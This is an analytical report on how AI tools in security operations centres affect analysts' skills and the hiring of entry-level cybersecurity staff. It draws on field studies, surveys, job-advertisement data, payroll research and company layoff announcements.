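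*A Sociotechnical, Practitioner-Centered Approach to Technology Adoption in Cybersecurity Operations* (Hahn, Mamoon and colleagues, 2026) describes one new recruit's use of an AI tool. Two researchers spent six months in 2025 with the SOC of a multinational company, working remotely like the rest of the team, and built AI tools with its staff. One tool turned an incident's records into a structured account of what had happened and why. The recruit used it regularly at the start of an investigation "to get an approach" and thought it could help train others. The recruit also said the tool made it easier to get back into the work after a month's holiday.

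The recruit may be learning by studying a good example before each attempt, or may be unable to begin without help. The recruit's satisfaction is consistent with both. Telling which is true would have required giving the recruit a case without the tool.

Hahn and colleagues report that the analysts treated the AI's output as provisional and considered whether it made sense, whether the tool gave consistent answers and whether checking the output took more effort than the tool saved. But the tools ran on a small language model on modest hardware, and the analysts had seen it fail. An early version that wrote database searches filled in made-up values, and the analysts complained until the researchers improved it. A much better model fails less often, so people have fewer chances to learn to doubt it.

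An analyst whom Thurner and colleagues interviewed gave the most pessimistic forecast. He or she compared investigation skills to map reading, which few people practice now that phones give directions, and expected SOCs to produce a generation of analysts who couldn't work without AI. Thurner and colleagues class this as a prediction rather than an observed effect. In ISC2's 2026 survey, by contrast, 48% of respondents said AI had made them more optimistic about their long-term careers in security. Both the forecast and the optimism could prove right, since experienced staff may do well even if newcomers learn less.

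### What people say and what they do

Thurner and colleagues found that participants did not always take the precautions they recommended. Almost everyone suggested having the AI look up the organization's own documents before answering, but only one participant used such a system. Participants advised running models on the employer's own computers to protect sensitive data, yet 19 of the 25 used commercial cloud services in their SOCs. The security chief of the large company said employees forwarded data to private email accounts to paste it into ChatGPT. Survey answers about careful validation may also overstate what people do, because people tend to describe the practice they believe in.

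*Like a Hammer, It Can Build, It Can Break* (Nath, Huang and colleagues, 2026) also found a difference between how people discuss AI and how they use it. The study analyzed 892 Reddit posts about language models in security work from December 2022 to September 2025. People most often discussed using AI for triage and incident response, but when they described what they had adopted, they more often mentioned low-risk tasks that they controlled and could easily check. Very few let AI handle an incident from start to finish. Nearly all the posts came from a single forum, and the researchers couldn't confirm that the posters worked in security, but the preference for easily checked work matches what happened at the university.

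The usage records also show that a survey answer such as "we use AI" can cover very different amounts of use. At eSentire, 34 of the 45 analysts were light users, while one person sent about 600 queries. At the university, three people accounted for 93% of the tickets. Someone who asks a chatbot one question a month and someone who won't open a ticket without an agent would both count as AI users in most surveys. AI probably affects their skills differently, and averaging their answers could hide a large effect on the heaviest users.

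In Swimlane's survey, 92% of respondents were confident that they could spot a bad recommendation. Fieldwork gives mixed evidence on whether analysts can. Analysts at the university did overrule the agent, often for good reasons, but nearly all their corrections removed an unnecessary warning. Those mistakes are easier to spot because the agent has already drawn attention to the alert. None of these studies tested how well analysts in a working SOC notice a threat that the AI has dismissed.

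The favorable findings on satisfaction also need some caution because Banstola, Hahn and their colleagues built the tools they were studying and worked beside the people who used them. Analysts may not want to criticize a colleague's project, and one university analyst said, "It's hard to find a critique." Xinming Ou and Daniel Lende of the University of South Florida worked on both studies, so the studies' agreement that analysts welcome tools built around their own work is not fully independent. Politeness is a less likely explanation for the usage records, since busy analysts were free to ignore the agent and did so for the first month.

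Together, these projects and the eSentire study followed 69 people at three organizations, all of which had agreed to let researchers in. A SOC that had bought an AI agent to cut staff might have been less willing to admit them, and its analysts might have been less enthusiastic.

Checking may also affect how people feel about the job. ITPro's *Cyber professionals are flocking to AI tools* reports a survey in which nearly half of security professionals said AI had reduced their stress at work, while 32% said it had increased it. The more stressed respondents were more likely to spend a long time deciding whether to trust the AI's output. Nine in ten had seen an AI recommendation lead to a wrong outcome, and half said their employer held the human decision-maker responsible, which gives analysts good reason to want evidence such as a screenshot.

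## Hiring records, job advertisements and reported layoffs

Everyone in those studies already worked in security. Hiring figures can show whether newcomers still get in, and they cover most of the labor market, but they rarely separate tier 1 analysts from other security workers. Neither the American nor the British figures count tier 1 posts separately, so the evidence on entry-level jobs has to come from several imperfect substitutes.

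### A profession that is still growing

The United States had 192,900 information security analysts in 2025, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Information Security Analysts*, a profile last updated in August 2026. The Bureau expects 233,400 by 2035, a rise of 21%, compared with 3% for all occupations. It expects AI to add to demand because companies that use more AI need more security. The occupation includes people who monitor networks and investigate breaches, as SOC analysts do, but also people who write security standards and plan for disasters.

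The Bureau has lowered its projection of ten-year job growth from 29% to 21%. O*NET's *Texas Employment Trends*, a page from a US database of occupations, still carries the previous projection, a rise from 182,800 jobs in 2024 to 234,900 in 2034. The new projection has slightly fewer jobs than that in 2035. Some of the drop in the growth rate reflects a higher starting point, since the profession seems to have added about 10,000 jobs in a year, but expected annual growth has still slowed from about 2.5% to 1.9%.

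The Bureau's figures don't show how beginners are doing, because they don't split the occupation by experience. The Bureau also doesn't really describe the job as a first job. It lists a bachelor's degree as the typical "entry-level education", along with up to five years in a related occupation, often as a network administrator.

The Bureau expects about 14,100 openings a year, roughly 4,100 from growth and the other 10,000 from people retiring or moving to other work. The profession could grow as projected without hiring any complete beginners if employers filled every opening with an experienced network administrator.

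### Job advertisements for beginners

British job ads provide the clearest breakdown by experience. The UK government's *Cyber security skills in the UK labour market 2025* covers jobs advertised up to the end of 2024 and counts a job as entry-level if it asks for less than one year of experience. The entry-level share fell from 25% in 2022 to 22% in 2023 and 17% in 2024. In 2024, ads for core security roles, where security is the main part of the job, fell 33% to an average of 2,698 a month.

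If those shares apply to all core ads, employers advertised about 890 entry-level jobs a month in 2023 and about 460 in 2024, a fall of almost half. If the entry-level share had stayed at 22%, the 2024 figure would have been about 590. So roughly two-thirds of the fall came from the overall decline in security hiring, and one-third from employers asking for more experience.

AI agents are unlikely to be the main cause, because the entry-level share had started falling by 2023, and Cisco and its partners date the shift from chatbots to agents to 2025. In late 2024, just over half of British security companies had staff who used AI in their daily work. Chatbots may have played some part, and employers may have held back on hiring because they expected better tools, but the ads aren't enough to confirm either explanation.

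The best-known count of cybersecurity job ads in the United States is CyberSeek, a joint project of NIST, the labor data company Lightcast, and CompTIA, an association that sells security certifications. NIST's *New CyberSeek Updates Reveal 57,000 Increase in Cybersecurity Job Openings* (2025) reported growing demand. The increase of 57,000 equals about 9% of the 663,434 ads found over 12 months in an earlier count published by WRAL TechWire.

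These totals cover much more than SOC work. CyberSeek's *Deciphering the Cybersecurity Job Market* (2025) lists 339,237 ads under "oversight and governance", a category that includes management and policy, for the year to March 2025. CyberSeek does sort roles into entry, middle and advanced levels, and it also lists "feeder" jobs outside security from which people often move into the field.

Cybersecurity employers were already advertising mostly for experienced people before ChatGPT was released. An older CyberSeek count, reported by ExecutiveGov, listed fewer than 9,000 openings for entry-level specialists, almost 28,000 for mid-level analysts and more than 61,000 for advanced engineers. Entry-level jobs were about 9% of the three groups combined. The article calls CyberSeek's data partner Emsi Burning Glass, a name the company dropped for Lightcast in 2022, so the count predates ChatGPT.

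Cisco's report gives the most recent figures by seniority, which come from the job site Indeed and cover the G7 countries. Security job ads from October 2025 to March 2026 were up 9.5% on the same months a year earlier. Ads with a senior job title rose by 65.0%, while those with a junior title rose by 5.9%, after falling by 0.6% in the previous half-year.

The contrast is less alarming for beginners than it looks, because it depends on a small number of ads. Only 0.7% of security ads have a junior title and 6.7% have a senior one. If those shares describe the earlier year, then for every 1,000 ads that year, there were 95 more a year later. About 44 of the additional ads had a senior title and fewer than one had a junior title. The other 51 or so added 5.5% to the 926 ads with neither label. Junior ads therefore grew about as fast as ads with neither label, while senior ads grew much faster.

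Some of that senior growth may come from employers adding "senior" to jobs they used to advertise without it. A tier 1 post advertised as "SOC analyst" would count as neither junior nor senior. SOC analysts make up 12% of the ads, but the report doesn't give the number of those posts that were open to beginners.

Requirements have clearly risen for AI skills, which employers asked for in an average of 28.5% of security ads in the latest half-year, twice the 14.2% of a year earlier. Cisco's report also cites an analysis by the consulting firm PwC, which found that entry-level roles in the occupations most exposed to AI were seven times as likely to require traditionally senior skills, such as leadership, as those in the least exposed. This is weaker evidence that requirements have risen, because office jobs probably required more of these skills than manual jobs even before AI.

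Fortune's (2026) report on the PwC research includes the remark that "the story isn't that entry-level work is disappearing" and says that employers want different skills. It also says that job ads have grown faster since 2012 in the occupations least exposed to AI. Because this trend began ten years before ChatGPT, it must have other causes as well.

The sources define "entry-level" so differently that their figures can't be combined:

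| Source | What counts as entry-level | Figure |
|---|---|---|
| Bureau of Labor Statistics | No separate count | 192,900 analysts of all levels in 2025 |
| ExecutiveGov, on an older CyberSeek count | Entry-level specialist roles | Fewer than 9,000 openings |
| UK government | Less than one year of experience required | 17% of ads in 2024 |
| Cisco, on Indeed data | A junior job title | 0.7% of ads, up 5.9% in a year |

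### Young workers in payroll records

The number of job ads can differ from the number of jobs because one ad can cover several posts and some employers advertise with little intention of hiring. Generative AI may encourage such ads by making them easier to write. Payroll records avoid this problem because they show whom companies pay.

The best-known payroll study is *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), first published in August 2025 and updated a year later. It uses records from ADP, which runs payrolls for American companies. It includes only companies with records for every month from January 2021 to June 2026, so that companies joining or leaving ADP don't distort the results. The resulting sample has 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers each month.

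They matched each worker's job title to a standard occupation and each occupation to a score for how much of its work a language model could do or speed up. Then they sorted the occupations into five groups by that score and compared employment in each age group with its level in November 2022, when ChatGPT came out.

Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10% in the other three. The ratio of the two gives the study's headline figure:

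0.89 / 1.10 ≈ 0.81.

Employment of young people in exposed jobs is therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with that of their less exposed peers, which is not the same as a 19% fall. The gap has widened from 15% a year earlier. Older workers show no comparable gap, and total employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations grew by about 4%.

The gap comes from reduced hiring. The rate at which young workers in exposed jobs leave or lose their jobs fell at least as much as in other occupations. Surveys of existing staff, like Swimlane's, would miss most of the gap.

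Brynjolfsson and colleagues also used data on how people use Anthropic's model Claude. Employment of young workers fell in occupations where people mostly handed tasks over to Claude. It didn't follow that pattern in occupations where people mostly used Claude to learn, check or improve their own work, and older workers' employment there tended to rise. Having an agent triage alerts is closer to handing tasks over, while asking a chatbot to explain a command is closer to learning. If SOCs follow the general pattern, tier 1 hiring is at risk and senior analysts are fairly safe.

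### Whether the payroll gap is due to AI

Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe their results as early indicators and don't claim that AI caused them. They did test several other explanations by comparing the most and least exposed fifths of occupations. This comparison uses companies with records going back to 2018:

| Adjustment | Employment growth for ages 22–25, most exposed compared with least exposed |
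|---|---|
| None | 17.9 points lower |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | 17.8 points lower |
| Working from home | 15.2 points lower |
| Share of workers with a degree | 9.1 points lower |
| All three together | 8.0 points lower |

Interest rates explain almost none of the gap, and it remains when the researchers leave out technology companies and computer occupations. It halves when they compare occupations with similar shares of graduates. With all three adjustments, the gap is 8 points, with a 95% margin of error of about 11 points either way, so it could be due to chance.

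The market may have worsened for all young graduates, who happen to work in exposed occupations. Or AI may be particularly good at what people learn in college, in which case adjusting for education removes part of the effect the study is meant to measure. The payroll data can't show which explanation is right.

Employment in exposed and less exposed occupations had also diverged at times before ChatGPT, especially during the pandemic. The gap is larger in the ADP sample than in national surveys. The sample includes only companies that survived the whole period, and its employment grew by 6.3% from November 2022 to June 2026, about twice the national rate of 3.1%.

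Edlich and Slok (2026), in *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*, found no detectable effect on employment. Their study for the investment firm Apollo compared 321 occupations from 2015 to 2025 and found slower wage growth in those where people use AI most. The employment result can be reconciled with that of Brynjolfsson and colleagues. If workers aged 22 to 25 make up 8% of an occupation, a 19% shortfall in their number lowers total employment by only about 1.5% (0.08 × 0.19), which a study of whole occupations could easily miss. The studies do disagree about pay, since Brynjolfsson and colleagues found little change in base pay.

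Security analysts are hard to pick out in any of this data. The ADP records almost certainly include some, since the official list of US occupations has a category for them. About one American worker in 800 is an information security analyst, so a sample of 3.5 to 5 million should contain roughly 4,000 to 6,000. That is too few to visibly affect the main results, which average hundreds of occupations. If fewer than a tenth of them are under 26, as in the whole sample, there would be a few hundred young analysts, enough to show a large fall in their numbers but not to explain it.

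### Missing jobs and new graduates

*Fewer Rungs, New Bridges*, a report published in November 2026, covers hiring more broadly. The Burning Glass Institute, a labor market research group, wrote it with RAISE US, an organization co-founded by former commerce secretary Gina Raimondo. Irwin and Brown (2026) describe its findings in *1m+ missing jobs*.

The researchers projected the 2005 to 2019 growth in American white-collar employment to the present. On that path, there would now be about 33.4 million such jobs, but there are about 31.9 million. They conclude that employers never hired the 1.5 million missing workers, rather than laying them off.

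The size of the gap depends heavily on the assumption that white-collar employment would have kept growing at its old rate. Lowering that assumed rate by just 0.7 percentage points a year after 2019 would eliminate the gap. Whatever the assumed trend, white-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The researchers name higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom as other possible causes.

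They also found that in industries that use a lot of AI, the entry-level share of job ads in the year to June 2026 was 3% to 8% below its average since 2021, while it hardly changed in the economy as a whole. This decline is modest. If 20% of ads had been for beginners, an 8% drop would bring the share down to 18.4%. The British security figure fell by about a third in two years, from 25% to 17%, so something beyond the general effect of AI on office work probably affected security hiring in Britain.

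*Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a working paper from the US Census Bureau, found that initial employment fell by 5 percentage points among new graduates with the most AI-exposed majors. Their earnings fell by 13%, partly because more of them took jobs in lower-paying sectors. Computing degrees are a common route into security and are probably among the exposed majors, but the summary results don't separate security from other careers.

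Hill (2026), in *A Clearer Picture of AI and the College Job Market*, thinks new research on college majors strengthens the evidence that AI plays a role, but still sees the correction in technology hiring as part of the explanation. Technology companies hired heavily during the pandemic and then stopped, which would have hurt computing graduates even without AI.

*White-collar opportunities drive job openings* (Irwin, 2026) reports that 4.6% of American jobs were vacant in October 2026, up from a low of 4.0% in December 2025. Finance and professional services led the increase, and finance is one of the largest employers of security analysts. But the hiring rate stayed flat. Employers may be about to hire more, or they may be slow to fill the jobs they advertise.

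### Companies that cited AI

In May 2025, CrowdStrike, which sells security software and monitors customers' networks, announced that it would cut about 500 jobs, or 5% of its staff. In a letter to employees, chief executive George Kurtz wrote that AI "flattens our hiring curve" and helps the company develop products faster.

The flatter hiring curve that CrowdStrike cited would explain why a growing company needs fewer new people, but not why it cut existing staff. CrowdStrike also said it would keep hiring engineers and people who work with customers. It had other reasons to save money, since a faulty update in July 2024 had crashed millions of Windows computers and led to lawsuits and concessions to customers. The announcement didn't break down the 500 jobs by role or seniority, so they may have included many junior analysts or none.

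Deepwatch, which runs SOC services for other companies, laid off dozens of people in November 2025. Its chief executive linked the cuts to faster investment in AI and automation. That does not mean AI already does the work of the people laid off, since a company can cut staff to pay for a technology long before it replaces them. If the technology disappoints, the company may have to hire again.

Companies also have reasons to attribute layoffs to AI when the cause is something else. Investors tend to prefer a company that is becoming more efficient to one that has hired too many people or lost customers. A security company that sells AI has another reason, because attributing its own layoffs to AI can help promote its product. To test such a claim, an outsider would need to know which jobs were cut, what software now does the work, and whether the company later refilled the posts or moved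 them abroad.

Arctic Wolf, another company that monitors customers' networks, claims that AI agents now resolve 60% of its investigations without a person, while people handle 2% alone and share the other 38% with AI. The figures appear in *AI is killing off entry-level cybersecurity jobs* (2026), an article in the Australian Computer Society's magazine, Information Age.

Even if these figures are accurate, they don't show how many analysts the company needs. People are still involved in 40% of investigations. If each of those took as long as before, the company would need as many analysts as before once total investigations reached two and a half times their earlier number (1 / 0.4). Growth beyond that would require more analysts, while faster work on the investigations that still involve people would reduce the number needed.

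The magazine's headline comes from Barracuda's survey, which covered 2,000 people in 16 countries, 200 of them in Australia. Among the Australians, 64% reported AI-related staff reductions, 45% at entry level and 33% in senior roles, so at least 14% reported both (45 + 33 − 64). These are shares of employers, not of jobs, but they suggest that beginners in Australia are more exposed than senior staff. Worldwide, Barracuda found an even split between the two levels.

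Other employers are creating entry-level routes into security work. Cisco's report describes a paid 12-month security apprenticeship in Washington, which the University of the District of Columbia runs with the consulting firm Accenture and two training organizations. Apprentices train for 15 weeks and then spend nine months on Accenture's delivery teams. In Britain, about 600 people start security apprenticeships each year. These programs show that some employers still consider beginners worth hiring, but they offer few places compared with the number of graduates looking for work.

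### Other reasons for fewer junior jobs

Tighter budgets are the most obvious alternative explanation to AI, and in Britain they probably mattered more. Ads for all security-related jobs fell by 41% in 2024, even more than ads for core security roles. An employer that triages alerts with AI has little reason to stop hiring security managers and engineers, so a slump this broad suggests that demand was weak in general. Beginners tend to suffer most in such a slump because employers can postpone hiring them with little immediate disruption.

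High interest rates contribute to tight budgets by making it more expensive to borrow and expand. They are a less convincing explanation for the American payroll gap, which kept widening long after rates had peaked. Even if companies are slow to respond to lower rates, that wouldn't explain why young workers fell behind mainly in occupations where people hand tasks over to AI.

Outsourcing could reduce junior jobs at one employer and create them at another. In Britain, 58% of public bodies, 31% of businesses and 24% of charities pay someone else for at least part of their security. When a hospital closes its own SOC and hires a monitoring company, the hospital's tier 1 jobs disappear, and the monitoring company may hire some beginners. One such company can serve many customers with a shared team, so the total number of junior jobs probably falls. If the new jobs are in another country, the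 national figures don't count them.

The number of British security graduates rose by about 20% in a single year, and the UK government estimates that about 6,000 graduates now enter the security job market annually. Another 2,500 people come from certificates and private training, and 600 from apprenticeships. That makes about 9,100 newcomers a year, compared with roughly 5,500 entry-level job ads in 2024, down from about 10,600 in 2023. The comparison is rough, since one ad may cover several posts and some people find work without one, but competition for first jobs clearly increased.

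With so many applicants, an employer can ask for two years' experience and still fill the post. In BambooHR's *The first step in the career ladder has vanished*, Gad Levanon, chief economist of the Burning Glass Institute, describes a similar surplus across the American economy, where the number of young people with degrees is growing faster than the number of jobs that require one. He also thinks employers see little reason to train graduates for work they expect to automate soon. If he is right, AI reduces hiring before it can do the job, and even a SOC that uses no AI might stop hiring beginners because it expects to automate their work.

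Security employers have long wanted experienced people. In the British security industry, 52% of recruits already worked in security, 28% came from other kinds of work and only 15% were starting their careers. This long-standing preference can explain why there are few entry-level jobs, but not why there are fewer than before.

### What would point to AI

Each of these causes should leave a different pattern in the hiring data:

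| Main cause | Expected pattern |
|---|---|
| Budget cuts or high interest rates | Hiring falls at all levels, including at employers without AI |
| Outsourcing | Junior posts fall at ordinary employers and rise at monitoring companies, perhaps abroad |
| Too many applicants | Requirements rise and junior pay stagnates, even where the number of posts holds up |
| Long-standing demand for experience | Entry-level jobs are scarce but no scarcer than before 2022 |
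| AI in the SOC | Junior hiring falls compared with senior hiring, mainly for triage, after an employer adopts the tools |

The available figures suggest more than one cause. The British slump in 2024 looks most like the result of budget cuts combined with too many applicants. The American payroll gap looks more like an effect of AI, because it affects young workers, arises through hiring and is largest where people hand over tasks, but it covers the whole economy rather than security alone. In the G7 job ads, senior security jobs are increasing relative to junior ones. AI could explain this, but so could employers having more experienced applicants to choose from.

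A direct test would compare SOCs that have adopted AI agents with similar ones that haven't. In an invented example, a hundred SOCs hired 200 beginners the year before they adopted agents and 120 the year after. Over the same period, beginner hiring at a hundred SOCs without agents fell from 200 to 160. This suggests that the first group would have hired about 160 without agents, so 40 of its 80 lost hires are associated with AI and the other 40 with the general market. If senior hiring fell by the same 20% in both groups, tighter budgets at the AI users would be unlikely to explain their larger drop in beginner hiring.

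Researchers would still need to check why some employers adopted AI and others did not. A company in financial trouble may buy an AI agent and freeze junior hiring for the same reason, and researchers could then wrongly attribute the freeze to the agent. They could check whether hiring changed before or after the agent was put to use, and whether it changed more for triage jobs than for junior jobs the agent can't do. They should also count junior jobs at any outside company that took over the work.

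The test could also understate AI's effect. If employers without agents have already stopped hiring beginners because they expect to buy one, as Levanon suggests, hiring of beginners will fall equally in both groups, and AI will seem to have had no effect.
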